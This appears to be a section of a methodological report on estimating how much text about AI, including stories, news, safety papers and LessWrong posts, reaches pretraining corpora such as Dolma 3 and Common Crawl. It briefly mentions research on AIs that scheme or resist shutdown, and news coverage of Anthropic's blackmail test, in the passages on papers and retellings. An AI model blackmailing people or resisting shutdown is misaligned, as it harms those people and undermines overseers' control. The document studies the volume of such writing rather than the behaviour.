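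Researchers can also stratify by venue or source. The saving is usually smaller, because most sources mix several kinds of text, but researchers get a separate estimate for each source and can combine the estimates using the number of times a model trains on each source.

### When a few novels hold most of the text

The sample sizes above are for shares of documents. Shares of tokens are harder to estimate because a single novel can change them substantially. In an invented sample of 1,000 documents, 990 are nonfiction with 1,200 tokens each, nine are short stories with 4,000 tokens each, and one is a novel with 120,000 tokens. Fiction makes up 1% of the documents and 11.6% of the tokens. Without the novel, fiction's share of tokens would have been 2.9%, and with a second novel it would have been 18.9%. The formula for a random sample of texts ignores these differences in length and would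 give a margin of error of only 2 points.

One solution is to draw random tokens instead of random documents, so that every draw counts equally. With 1,000 draws, a share of 11.6% has a margin of about 2 points, unless many draws fall in the same few books. Another solution is to put very long documents in a separate group and label all of them. If 300 of 100,000 documents have more than 50,000 tokens, people can check their titles and opening pages in a few days, and that group then has no sampling error.

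Taking many passages from each document adds little information, because passages from one document usually have the same stance. If researchers take m passages per document and the correlation between their labels is ρ, the variance of the estimate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent passages. With ten passages from each of 100 documents and a correlation of 0.9, that factor is 9.1, so the 1,000 passages contain about as much information as 110 independent ones.

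Websites and authors can dominate in the same way. In Gupta and colleagues' data, 2% of the users who requested fiction accounted for more than 80% of the conversations requesting it. When the researchers kept only one conversation per user, fiction's share of the whole dataset fell from 34% to 7.1%. Both figures are useful. The higher one describes the text a model trained on the conversations would read, but it depends on very few people, so its interval should be much wider than the number of conversations suggests.

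A cluster bootstrap can estimate that interval. It repeatedly draws whole documents, websites or authors with replacement, as many as in the original sample, and recalculates the share each time. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* did this 10,000 times with 82 papers. Each time, it also varied the sensitivity and specificity at random to include the uncertainty in the labelling.

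### Errors that a single accuracy figure hides

Error rates often change from one source to another. *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection* (Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina, 2024) tested how well language models could choose between two genres when given five examples of each task. GPT-4o was right 90.4% of the time when the examples were on the same topic as the test texts, but only 68.8% of the time when they were on other topics. Telling it to judge style and purpose and ignore the topic raised the lower figure to 76.0%. Newer models may be less sensitive to the topic of the examples, but researchers should still choose examples from several topics and venues and check accuracy on each source separately.

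A correction can be badly wrong if it uses an accuracy measured on a different kind of text. Suppose a labeller has 85% sensitivity on both forum posts and news, but its specificity is 95% on forum posts and 90% on news. If it labels 12% of news as fiction, the true share is 0.02 / 0.75 = 2.7%. Using the forum specificity would give 8.75%, more than three times as much. A similar problem arises if researchers measure sensitivity on whole documents and use it to correct a count of passages, since a labeller may recognise a novel easily but miss most of its paragraphs.

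A labeller may also judge a text by its website instead of its content. It might call everything on a fan-fiction site fiction, including the authors' notes, and everything on LessWrong analysis, including the stories. Its overall accuracy could still be high, because most texts on each site are of the expected kind. Measuring accuracy only on stories from forums and essays from story sites is a better test than hiding the web address, because the address can be real evidence of the author's intention. Researchers can also attach a false address to some texts and see how many labels change.

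Short excerpts cause another kind of error. Piper and Zhou's F1 was 0.80 on single sentences, 0.87 on three and 0.90 on five. In the data that Roussinov and colleagues used, people could identify topic and genre with about 90% accuracy from 1,000 characters, or roughly 170 words. But those texts came from recognisable genres, such as reviews and news. An invented laboratory report may look sincere for several pages, until an author's note at the end reveals that it is a story. To check for this, researchers can label the same documents using one paragraph, one page and the full text. If the share labelled as fiction keeps changing as the excerpts get longer, the excerpts are still too short.

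If the labelling model and the model that checks it make the same mistakes, they can agree on most texts while the estimated share of each kind is badly wrong. A third language model may not help if it was trained on similar data. The reliable check is for people to label a random sample of texts from every category the models assigned, including texts on which all the models agree, and to publish these human labels with the confusion matrix for each source.

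## Estimating volume from counts of stories, news, papers and forum posts

Sampling a corpus can't reveal stories that the search never found or that every labelling model misread. A second estimate can avoid those errors by starting outside the corpus. Researchers count stories, news articles, papers and forum posts about AI where people publish them, then work out how much of that text would reach a training corpus:

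tokens in the corpus = items × mean tokens per item × fraction crawled × copies kept

The items are published works about AI. The fraction crawled is the share of them whose text reaches the corpus despite paywalls, gaps in the crawl and quality filters. Copies kept is the average number of copies of each of those works left after deduplication. For example, if people have published 1,000 stories of 5,000 tokens each, and a fifth of them reach the corpus with an average of 1.5 copies each, the corpus contains 1,000 × 5,000 × 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.5 million tokens from these stories.

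Estimating volume from a count requires the mean length, because long works hold most of the text. In *lesswrong 260509*, a dataset of public posts and comments on LessWrong up to May 2026, the median post has 577 words and the mean is 1,324. Multiplying the number of posts by the median would leave out more than half the text.

### Stories

No catalogue appears to count stories about AI, so researchers must start from broader collections. According to Wikipedia's article *Internet Speculative Fiction Database*, that database listed 2.38 million titles by 283,651 authors in June 2025, but these include fantasy and ghost stories unrelated to AI. Many of the works appeared only in books and paid magazines, so they would enter training data mainly through book collections, which need a separate estimate.

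Fan fiction is the largest body of stories that anyone can read free online. Archive of Our Own, a non-profit fan fiction site, held 17.88 million works on every subject in July 2026. Writers label their works with tags, but searching these is a quick but unreliable way to count stories about AI, because writers don't have to tag every character and some tags that mention AI describe how a work was made. Ellipsus, a company that makes writing software, found more than 5,000 works under the tag "Created Using Generative AI", and a search for any tag that mentions AI would count them as stories about AI.

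Tags are also a poor guide to how a story portrays its machines. In *Embracing the Robotic*, Hogerhuis (2026) describes robots in popular culture as stand-ins for people whom others treat as less than human, and studies how fan writers rework that tradition. A fan story of this kind belongs in a count of AI fiction but may contain no warning about AI.

Films have the best long-run data. *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, from the newsletter Stat Significant, used a custom-trained model to find AI characters in more than 24,000 Wikipedia film summaries. AI characters became more common in the 1980s and again from the 2010s, and they now appear in nearly 15% of mainstream films. About half of them are villains, a proportion that has stayed steady for seventy years.

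The 15% should not be applied to fan fiction, because much of it concerns bands, television dramas and romances between their characters. *Time Horizons of Futuristic Fiction* (Wythoff and Leane, 2025) provides another series, the release years of about 2,500 English-language books, films, games and other works set in the future. It could show when futuristic stories were popular, but it isn't specific to AI and is far too small to measure volume.

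The fraction crawled is also uncertain. The Organization for Transformative Works, which runs the archive, advises writers in *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive* to restrict their works to registered users, which should give "some protection against large-scale scraping". But Ellipsus reports that someone scraped most of the archive and put the dataset online, so a developer could have the stories even if Common Crawl doesn't.

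### News

News is easier to count because several projects monitor it continuously. The largest, GDELT, records online news from around the world. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, searched GDELT for 41 AI terms. Couaran, Pathania and Nair (2026), in *Framing Generative AI Governance in Online News*, included only articles that had both a term for generative AI and a sign that they concerned policy. *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* covers only ChatGPT. Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used the European Commission's news monitor.

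| Source | What it counts | Period | Articles | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allaham and colleagues | 41 AI terms, in English | January 2022 to October 2024 | 1,218,058 | 35,800 |
| Couaran and colleagues | Generative AI and its governance | November 2022 to June 2026 | 1,116,091 | 25,400 |
| Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues | Generative AI in mainstream media | January 2022 to July 2025 | 293,729 | 6,800 |
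| *Method, Mind, and Morality* | Broad AI terms, in English-language newspapers | January 2018 to June 2024 | 530,445 | 6,800 |
| *A computational mapping* | ChatGPT, in over 100 languages | Two years from its launch | 141,509 | 5,900 |

The monthly averages differ by a factor of six, mostly because of what each search looked for and where. A wide search also picks up articles that have little to do with AI. For example, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), from the same research group as the GDELT search for 41 terms, includes "virtual reality" and "facial recognition" among its keywords. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, the average article had 789 words, but only 84 were within two sentences of a search term. Counting only those words would cut the estimated volume of AI news by about nine tenths.

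Counts can also be too low. GDELT's article search returns at most 250 results per request, so a daily query for a common term can miss articles on a busy day. Of these counts, only the newspaper one begins before 2022.

Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues found fewer than 1,000 articles a month on generative AI throughout 2022. The number had increased twelvefold by June 2023, then nearly halved by March 2025. Attention to danger followed a different course. Couaran and colleagues' monthly score for risk and safety framing rose from 0.16 in November 2022 to 1.63 in October 2023, then fell to 0.25 by June 2026. A share of risk coverage measured in late 2023 would therefore be a poor guide to other years.

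Allaham and colleagues are again the best source for the share of AI news about catastrophic risk. They kept 163,314 articles from national news outlets with a rated political leaning, but could retrieve the text of only 42,853 (26.2%) because of paywalls and dead links. GPT-4o summarised the harms in each article and sorted them into categories. It found at least one harm in 16,312 articles, or 38% of those retrieved. Existential risk, which here includes loss of control and misalignment, came up in 7.24% of the 16,312, or about 2.8% of the retrieved articles.

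These shares are approximate, since GPT-4o put about 15% of a test set of harms into clearly wrong categories. They also include articles that mention extinction in only one sentence. Still, alarming coverage is also in the minority in other research. Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues classed less than 30% of mainstream articles on generative AI as negative. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a 2018 study of British media in which nearly 60% of AI articles were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements.

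### Papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, uses a machine-learning model to identify AI safety research in a database of hundreds of millions of articles. The project's newest figures, in *AI safety*, include 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an American organisation. That is 21% of the world total, which is therefore about 56,000.

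That number depends on a very wide definition. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* lists data poisoning, gender bias and explainable machine learning among the prominent clusters. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that the researchers chose to include more than existential risk. Most papers on bias assert that real AI systems cause harm, so they count as sincere risk analysis, but they don't describe AIs that scheme or resist shutdown.

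The annual number of AI safety papers rose from around 1,800 in 2017 to over 7,000 in 2022, according to DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024). A later release, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*, reports 312% growth from 2018 to 2023 and says that the model used to identify the papers sometimes includes irrelevant ones.

Researchers who need a yearly series should take every year from the same release, because subtracting one release's total from the next doesn't give a reliable count for the added year. The first release has about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022, and the second has about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. If only the years covered had changed, 2023 would have about 15,000 more articles than the 1,800 in 2017, or 16,800. Growth of 312% from 2018 to 2023 would then mean about 4,100 articles in 2018, more than twice as many as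 in 2017. More likely, the database or the classifier changed between releases.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a LessWrong post, uses a narrower count and finds much faster growth. Safety papers at three leading machine-learning conferences increased more than 100-fold from 2019 to 2026, and their share of accepted papers rose more than 25-fold. Interpretability, the study of how models work inside, was the largest subject. If these papers are like the ones people mean when they blame safety research, the broad count greatly understates how fast that writing has grown.

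Narrow collections also have gaps. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a collection that relied heavily on arXiv. Readers soon pointed out that it was missing work from Distill and Transformer Circuits, two websites that publish research directly.

### Forum essays

LessWrong is unusually easy to measure. *lesswrong 260509* contains 45,933 posts, totaling about 61 million words, and 906,338 comments, which average 106 words and total about 96 million. Counting only the posts therefore leaves out more than half of the writing on the site, but a crawler that saves a post's page will often save the comments too. A post with its average share of comments is about 3,400 words, or 4,600 tokens at the usual three quarters of a word per token.

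Harley-ml counted 54.0 million words and 96.4 million tokens in the 26,517 posts of the smaller *lesswrong* dataset. That is 1.79 tokens per word, compared with the usual 1.33. The older GPT-2 tokeniser and the links and formulas in the posts may explain the difference. At 1.79 tokens per word, a post with its comments comes to 6,100 tokens.

Posts in this smaller dataset average 2,035 words, about 50% more than in the larger one, but the two datasets have fairly similar total word counts. The extra posts in the larger dataset are probably short, including some of its 2,095 event notices and 5,516 link posts. Total words are therefore a safer basis for an estimate than the number of posts or the mean length alone.

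Both datasets cover every subject, and AI came to dominate LessWrong only around 2022. The larger dataset gives the date of every post, so labeling a sample by subject would produce a yearly series. On the related Effective Altruism Forum, *EA EDA looking at forum trends across 2023* (2024) found that AI safety became the biggest topic in 2023, even though overall activity fell.

Volunteers at StampyAI maintain the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, which is closer to a collection of writing about AI risk alone. It has 14,271 documents from arXiv, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, research blogs and video transcripts. Its 472 megabytes amount to about 118 million tokens, at roughly four bytes per token. According to its documentation, the LessWrong posts give too much weight to doom and existential risk. The collection is also incomplete. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview*, which introduced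 the first version in 2022, reports that a classifier trained on the articles could find relevant ones missing from the collection.

### The four estimates

The table below applies the formula to a corpus like Dolma 3, with web pages and papers up to the end of 2024, no book collection and one pass over everything. Each cell gives a low, a middle and a high value. Values in bold come from the sources above or are calculated from them, and the rest are assumptions.

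| Input | AI fiction | AI news | AI safety papers | Forum posts on AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 40,000 / 200,000 / 1 million | **240,000** / **1.2 million** / 6 million | 40,000 / **56,000** / 75,000 | 8,000 / 15,000 / 30,000 |
| Mean tokens | 4,000 / 8,000 / 16,000 | 800 / **1,050** / 1,400 | 7,000 / 10,000 / 15,000 | **1,800** / **4,600** / **6,100** |
| Fraction crawled | 0.05 / 0.15 / 0.45 | 0.10 / **0.26** / 0.60 | 0.20 / 0.40 / 0.80 | 0.40 / 0.70 / 0.95 |
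| Copies kept | 1 / 1.2 / 1.5 | 0.5 / 0.8 / 1 | 1 / 1.3 / 2 | 1 / 1.3 / 2 |

The middle estimate for stories assumes that Archive of Our Own had 14 million works by the end of 2024, that 1% of them were about AI, and that other sites held 60,000 more stories about AI. For news, the low estimate includes only national outlets, and the high estimate allows for earlier years and articles that GDELT missed. The 0.26 is the fraction of articles that Allaham and colleagues could retrieve. A crawler that visited each article on the day it was published would find fewer dead links but the same paywalls.

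The number of copies kept can be below 1 for news because GDELT counts a news agency's report once for every website that carries it, and deduplication removes most of those copies. More than one copy of a forum post can remain because mirror sites such as GreaterWrong republish it. The low estimate of forum post length excludes comments.

Multiplying the middle values for fiction gives 200,000 × 8,000 × 0.15 × 1.2 = 288 million tokens. With all four low values the result is 8 million, and with all four high values it is 10.8 billion. Those extremes are 1,350 times apart, but it is unlikely that every input is at its lowest or highest at once. If the errors are independent, the overall ratio of high to low, R, follows from the ratios r for the separate inputs:

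ln R = √[(ln r₁)² + (ln r₂)² + (ln r₃)² + (ln r₄)²]

For fiction, the four ratios are 25, 4, 9 and 1.5, so R is about 64. Dividing and multiplying the middle estimate by √64 = 8 gives a range of 36 million to 2.3 billion tokens.

| Kind | All low | Middle | All high | Range if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI fiction | 8 million | 288 million | 10.8 billion | 36 million to 2.3 billion |
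| AI news | 10 million | 262 million | 5.0 billion | 39 million to 1.7 billion |
| AI safety papers | 56 million | 291 million | 1.8 billion | 116 million to 730 million |
| Forum posts on AI risk | 6 million | 63 million | 348 million | 22 million to 181 million |

The middle estimates for fiction, news and papers are almost equal, but this is partly a coincidence of the assumptions. The ranges are more informative, and fiction's is by far the widest. The number of stories accounts for about 60% of fiction's uncertainty (measured by the squared logarithms in the formula) and the fraction crawled for another 28%. The fraction crawled matters most for papers, because nobody knows how many of the 56,000 have full text outside a publisher's paywall.

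Sincere risk analysis here includes only the 38% of news articles that report a harm, which gives 100 million tokens. Papers add 291 million and forums add 63 million, for a total of 454 million, about 1.6 times the estimate for fiction. That total is well within the range for fiction, so these estimates can't establish which is larger.

Changing what counts can reverse even the middle ranking. If only text about AIs that escape human control counts, just 2.8% of the news qualifies, or about 7 million tokens. If a tenth of the safety papers and all of the forum posts also qualify, they add 29 million and 63 million, which brings risk analysis to 99 million. If half of the AI fiction has a hostile machine, the same share as in films, fiction comes to 144 million tokens, about 45% more than risk analysis.

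The *AI Alignment Research Dataset* provides a rough check on the smaller figure. It contains about 118 million tokens, while a tenth of the papers and the 15,000 forum posts would contain about 56 + 69 = 125 million before any losses in crawling. The agreement must be partly luck, since the dataset includes only selected forum posts and adds blogs and videos, but it suggests that the assumptions aren't wrong by a factor of ten.

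Reading a modest random sample of stories would improve the estimate for fiction. If researchers read 5,000 random works from Archive of Our Own and found that 50 featured an AI, the true share would be between about 0.7% and 1.3%. Similar samples from other story sites might reduce the uncertainty in the number of stories from 25-fold to fourfold. The overall range for fiction would then shrink from 64-fold to about 20-fold, and the largest source of uncertainty would be the fraction of stories crawled.

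If the corpus is open, researchers can measure the product of the fraction crawled and the number of copies kept. They take a distinctive sentence from each of several hundred known stories and search for it with an exact-phrase index. If 500 sentences produce 90 matches, the product is 0.18, the average number of copies per story in the corpus. They should try several sentences from different parts of each work, because a famous line may also appear in reviews and a crawler may have saved only one chapter.

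### Retellings

A count of works leaves out what other people write about them. Unless a film's script or subtitles are online, nearly all the text it adds to a web corpus comes from reviews, plot summaries, fan wikis and arguments. Suppose 3,000 such pages about one famous film survive deduplication, and each has 600 tokens about the film. Together they contain 1.8 million tokens about it, 60 times as many as a 30,000-token screenplay.

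Most films get far less attention than that. If 1,500 of the 24,000 films on Wikipedia feature an AI and each is retold on an average of 100 pages, the retellings come to 1,500 × 100 × 600 = 90 million tokens, nearly a third of the middle estimate for AI fiction. With an average of 500 pages, they would come to 450 million tokens, which is more than that estimate. A few famous films would probably supply most of the total. Stat Significant found two main groups among the films that other Wikipedia pages mention most often: science fiction from the 1970s and 1980s, and recent franchises. People therefore still retell the stories of older machines such as HAL and the Terminator, although most films from their time are no longer discussed.

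Safety research is also retold in the news. If 300 news articles each included 400 tokens about the findings of a 10,000-token paper, the coverage would total 120,000 tokens, twelve times the paper's length. A striking experiment such as Anthropic's blackmail test can attract this much coverage, but most of the 56,000 papers probably attract none.

Retellings add to the count for risk analysis but not for fiction, because a news report on the blackmail test counts as risk analysis while a plot summary of *2001* doesn't count as fiction. That is reasonable for measuring what authors assert, but someone who wants to know how much text a film or paper led to should report totals both with and without retellings.

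Researchers must also avoid counting the same text twice. The 300 news articles are already in the news total, so multiplying the paper's length by 13 and then adding that total would count them again. Researchers can prevent this by counting each document once, under its own type, and separately recording which work it retells.

AI wrote some of the recent retellings. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the firm Graphite classified 55,400 English-language articles from Common Crawl and found that within a year of ChatGPT's release, 35.9% of new articles were written mainly by AI. The share has been around half since early 2025. Catalogues of stories, papers and newspapers miss most of this text. A sample from the corpus would include whatever part of it passed the filters, so estimates from catalogues and from samples should diverge for pages written after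 2022.

### Comparing the two estimates

Tice and colleagues' filter flagged 9.30% of pretraining data, a much larger share than these estimates give. The middle estimates for the four kinds of text add up to 0.9 billion tokens, or about 0.01% of the 9.1 trillion tokens in Dolma 3's web pages and papers before weighting. With every input at its high value, the total is 18 billion tokens, or 0.2%, which is about a 47th of the share that the filter flagged. Different dates don't explain the gap, because the web pages in Tice and colleagues' corpus are from before 2023, when people had written less about AI.

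Part of the gap comes from flagged pages that aren't about AI. But even if only 40% of the flagged text is about AI, the counted stories, news, papers and forum posts make up a small fraction of it. The rest would have to be tutorials, product pages, job advertisements, company blogs, comments and other writing that nobody has catalogued, along with any news and stories that the counts missed. The gap therefore indicates that most AI text is neither fiction nor safety research, but it is almost no help in estimating the ratio between those two.

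A useful comparison covers one kind of text at a time, in the same corpus, over the same dates and before any weighting. Under the same rough assumptions as before, that 1.9% of web text is creative writing and 1% of that is about AI, Dolma 3's 8.14 trillion tokens of web pages would contain 1.5 billion tokens of AI fiction. The outside estimate is 288 million tokens, about a fifth as much, but its range extends to 2.3 billion, so the two are compatible.

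If the corpus estimate and the outside estimate still differed after researchers had improved both, the direction of the gap would help to explain it. A much higher corpus estimate might mean that the outside count left out many stories on personal websites, or that the labelling model labelled film reviews as fiction. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by reading a hundred random texts that the model labelled as fiction and checking where each was published. A much higher outside estimate would suggest that the stories exist but the crawler never collected them, a filter removed them, or the search for AI text missed them.

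Researchers can locate that kind of loss by following known stories through every stage. The numbers here are invented.

| Stage | Stories remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI stories drawn from outside lists | 500 | |
| Found in the raw crawl | 200 | 40% |
| Found in the filtered corpus | 90 | 45% |
| Flagged by the keyword search | 60 | 67% |
| Labelled as fiction | 50 | 83% |

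In this example, 90 of the 500 stories reached the corpus, so the fraction crawled is 0.18, slightly above the 0.15 in the estimate. The search and the labelling model together found only 50 of those 90, so a corpus estimate that ignored the losses would be too low by a factor of 1.8. The same set of stories corrects both estimates and also provides the recall for fiction, which would otherwise require reading many random unflagged pages.

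The lists have to include obscure stories as well as famous ones. A story that its author tagged "artificial intelligence" probably uses those words in the text, so the keyword search will find it more easily than an untagged story about an AI-run house called Iris. If all 500 stories came from tags, the measured recall would be too high and the corrected total still too low. Reading a random sample of works from an archive to see which involve an AI avoids this bias, but if only 1% do, finding 500 stories would take about 50,000 works.

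Averaging the two estimates would improve accuracy very little. Suppose a good corpus sample is accurate to within a factor of 1.3, and the outside estimate for fiction to within a factor of 8. Weighting each by the inverse of its squared error on a logarithmic scale gives the outside estimate less than 2% of the weight. For an open corpus, the outside estimate is useful because it can expose mistakes that a larger sample would repeat. For a closed model, it may be the only estimate available for fan fiction, recent news or any other source that public crawls cover badly, and the fraction crawled then has to be guessed.

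## Measuring growth across successive web crawls

To measure directly how fast writing about AI builds up in the text that models train on, researchers can take Common Crawl snapshots from different years, apply the same filter and labels to each, and compare the shares. Counting stories, articles, papers and forum posts where people publish them shows only how fast writing about AI is growing.

The steps before the filter also have to stay the same. Olmo 3's developers removed near-duplicates across all their snapshots and kept the most recently crawled copy, so a story from 2014 that was still online in 2024 would look like a text from 2024. It is safer to start from the raw snapshots, extract the text with one program and remove duplicates within each snapshot separately. People also need to label a sample from every year, because the same filter's precision and recall can change as the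 web changes.

The best model for such a study is *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), though it measures the share of pages that AI wrote or edited. The researchers ran the same detectors on 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They divided sites into six groups by how well other sites link to them and sampled from each, because a simple random sample would contain few pages from the most prominent sites. They assumed that almost no AI-written text was online before 2022, so they used the pages flagged in 30 early snapshots to measure false positives.

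A filter for text about AI has no such clean period, because people wrote about AI long before 2022, but some of its individual terms do. Anthropic's Claude didn't exist in 2019, so the pages that contain "Claude" in a 2019 snapshot show how often the word means a person.

### The nearest published series

No published series appears to track text about AI through successive Common Crawl snapshots. The closest ones track words that chatbots overuse. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, which documents a large web corpus, reports the frequency in each crawl of seven expressions, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". Their frequency was roughly constant until a crawl in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and then rose steeply.

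In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) counted a longer list of such words on pages published after ChatGPT's release. The rate rose from 11.9 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 25.7 a year later, then barely changed, reaching 26.0 in early 2026. Over those last two years, the share of .com pages with signs of AI authorship more than doubled, from 3.8% to 9.4%. Newer models may use the listed words less. The fixed word list stopped tracking the growth of AI writing within about a year, and a list of AI terms could likewise stop tracking the growth of text about AI.

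These series are also a poor measure of how much text is about AI. When someone posts a chatbot's recipe with its disclaimer included, the page adds another occurrence of "large language model" to the web even though it is a recipe.

### Old pages in new crawls

A snapshot's date is when the crawler fetched the pages, which may be many years after someone wrote them. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on 10% of the English pages in the July 2026 snapshot, but on 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. If x is the share of pages published since then, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of older pages, then

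0.10 = 0.35x + 0.01(1 − x), so x ≈ 0.26

On these figures, only about a quarter of the snapshot dates from the three and a half years since ChatGPT appeared. The estimate is rough because, according to the Pew Research Center's methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and those pages aren't a random subset. If AI wrote a smaller share of the undated new pages than of the dated ones, new pages would make up more of the snapshot.

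Old pages make any change in what people write look smaller than it is. If n is the fraction of pages that are new, and the surviving old pages resemble the earlier snapshot, then

share among new pages = [share in later snapshot − (1 − n) × share in earlier snapshot] / n

For example, if text about AI rises from 2% of one snapshot to 5% of the next, and a quarter of the pages in the second are new, AI text makes up (5 − 0.75 × 2) / 0.25 = 14% of the new pages. The 5% figure is the right one for estimating what was in a model's training data, while 14% is a better estimate of how much people are now writing about AI.

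Dating individual pages is harder. Thompson (2024), in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, uses the Last-Modified date that some web servers send with a page. That date can be misleading because a server that builds a page on request may report the time of the request. Another option is to search earlier snapshots for the same text. The text must have been written by the date of the first snapshot that contains it, but it may be much older.

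### Changing sites and blocked crawlers

Each snapshot is also a different sample of sites. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, treat the web as an urn from which Common Crawl repeatedly draws. In their model, the fraction of one crawl's domains that reappear t crawls later is

κ + (1 − κ) × c × αᵗ

Here κ is the fraction of domains that every crawl visits, c is the fraction of the other domains that each crawl reaches, and α is the fraction of these other domains that survive from one crawl to the next. For 2020 to 2025, they estimate that κ is about 0.4. The remaining domains, roughly 60%, appear in some crawls but not others, partly because sites are created and shut down and partly because of Common Crawl's rules for selecting what to fetch.

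Comparing only the sites that appear in both snapshots removes the effect of turnover in which sites were crawled. It also leaves out every site that started between the two snapshots, including those of many new AI companies, so researchers should report the result for all sites as well.

Blocking is a more serious problem because it affects some kinds of text far more than others. Website owners can list unwanted crawlers in a file called robots.txt. Obeying it is voluntary, but Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, does. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that 9.5% of the million most visited websites blocked CCBot. Leading news sites block it much more often. Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers* cites an early tracker of mostly American news sites, around 40% of which blocked CCBot. Search Engine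 Journal reports a later check of 100 top British and American news sites, 75% of which blocked it. The samples differ, so the increase is only approximate.

Many of the most striking figures concern crawlers other than Common Crawl's. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) found that nearly 45% of news tokens on the largest sites in three training corpora were restricted in April 2024, compared with 3% a year earlier. But it counted a site as restricted if the site fully blocked any of several organisations' crawlers. The largest sites in one corpus, C4, blocked OpenAI from 25.9% of tokens and Common Crawl from 13.3%. A page that blocks only OpenAI can still enter a Common Crawl snapshot.

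Longpre and colleagues expected crawls to shift away from news and forums and towards shops and organisations' own sites. FineWeb shows some sign of this. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared its 2020 and 2025 releases and found that sources rated highly factual fell from 0.46% of tokens to 0.26%. Other things also changed in those five years, so crawler blocking may explain only part of the fall.

A corpus that combines many snapshots will usually include the articles a newspaper published before it blocked the crawler, but not the later ones. Blocking began in 2023, as coverage of AI surged, so the missing articles are unusually likely to be about AI. Common Crawl therefore probably understates the growth of AI news. Its trend may also differ from the trend in a particular company's data, because several papers, including *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, have allowed OpenAI's crawlers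 while blocking others.

Old snapshots could also change. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports that an industry group asked Common Crawl in April 2026 to honour publishers' requests to remove content from dozens of websites. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) describes a further demand in June. If Common Crawl deletes the articles, a researcher who repeats a measurement of the 2021 snapshot will find less news than before. A researcher who kept a list of the sampled addresses could at least detect the loss.

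A change in the mix of sites can even hide growth. In an invented corpus, news falls from 20% of tokens to 10%, while risk analysis rises from 2% to 3% of news and stays at 0.1% of everything else. Risk analysis then falls from 0.48% of the corpus to 0.39%, although no kind of site publishes a smaller proportion of it. A standard decomposition separates the two effects, using averages of the earlier and later values:

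- Change within kinds of site: 0.15 × (3% − 2%) = +0.15 points
- Change in the mix of sites: 2.5% × (0.10 − 0.20) + 0.1% × (0.90 − 0.80) = −0.24 points

Visokay and colleagues used this method to find out why AI-written pages had become more common. The rise was 21.7 points, of which 15.7 came from AI-written pages becoming more common within the two least-linked groups of sites, mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal pages. Only 1.4 points came from those groups making up more of the crawl.

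### When the words change

Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025) examined 2.5 million page visits by 900 American adults in March 2025. About 7% of the visits were to pages with an AI-related term. Under 0.05% were to pages that focused on AI or showed an active interest in it, which is fewer than one in 140 of the matching visits. Shops now put "AI" on ordinary products, and many matches came from phrases such as "AI-powered", Amazon's automatic review summaries, and a link to Meta's assistant at the side of Facebook pages.

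In 2020, a shop might have advertised a "smart" air purifier that kills germs, and Tice and colleagues' filter could easily have missed the page. If the shop later changes "smart" to "AI", the filter flags the page because it contains both "AI" and "kills", so the amount of matching text grows even though the product is the same. Labelling such pages as passing mentions and counting only the tokens in passages about AI removes most of this false growth.

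New names cause the opposite error, making growth look smaller than it is. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) collected 270,929 Reddit posts and comments from education communities, and 23.1% of them named a tool such as ChatGPT without using the word "AI". If a search for "AI" alone missed 5% of such writing in 2021 and misses 23.1% now, a true doubling would look like growth of 62%. Researchers should therefore include terms from every period in the filter and apply the whole list to every snapshot.

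Labelling errors can also change from one crawl to the next. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that news sentences presented AI, especially ChatGPT, as a speaker much more often after ChatGPT's release. A classifier trained on older text, in which most talking machines were fictional, might mistake a news report that quotes a chatbot for fiction.

### Machine-written text

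Estimates of how much of the web AI has written differ mainly because some cover everything online and others only new pages.

| Source | What it covers | Written or edited by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 snapshot | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 snapshot | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages in that snapshot dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
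| Graphite | New English articles, early 2025 to early 2026 | About 50%, mainly AI-written |

The Pew methodology also cites Dolezal and colleagues, who used the Internet Archive and found AI text on 35% of newly published websites. All of these estimates are well below Europol's 2022 forecast that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

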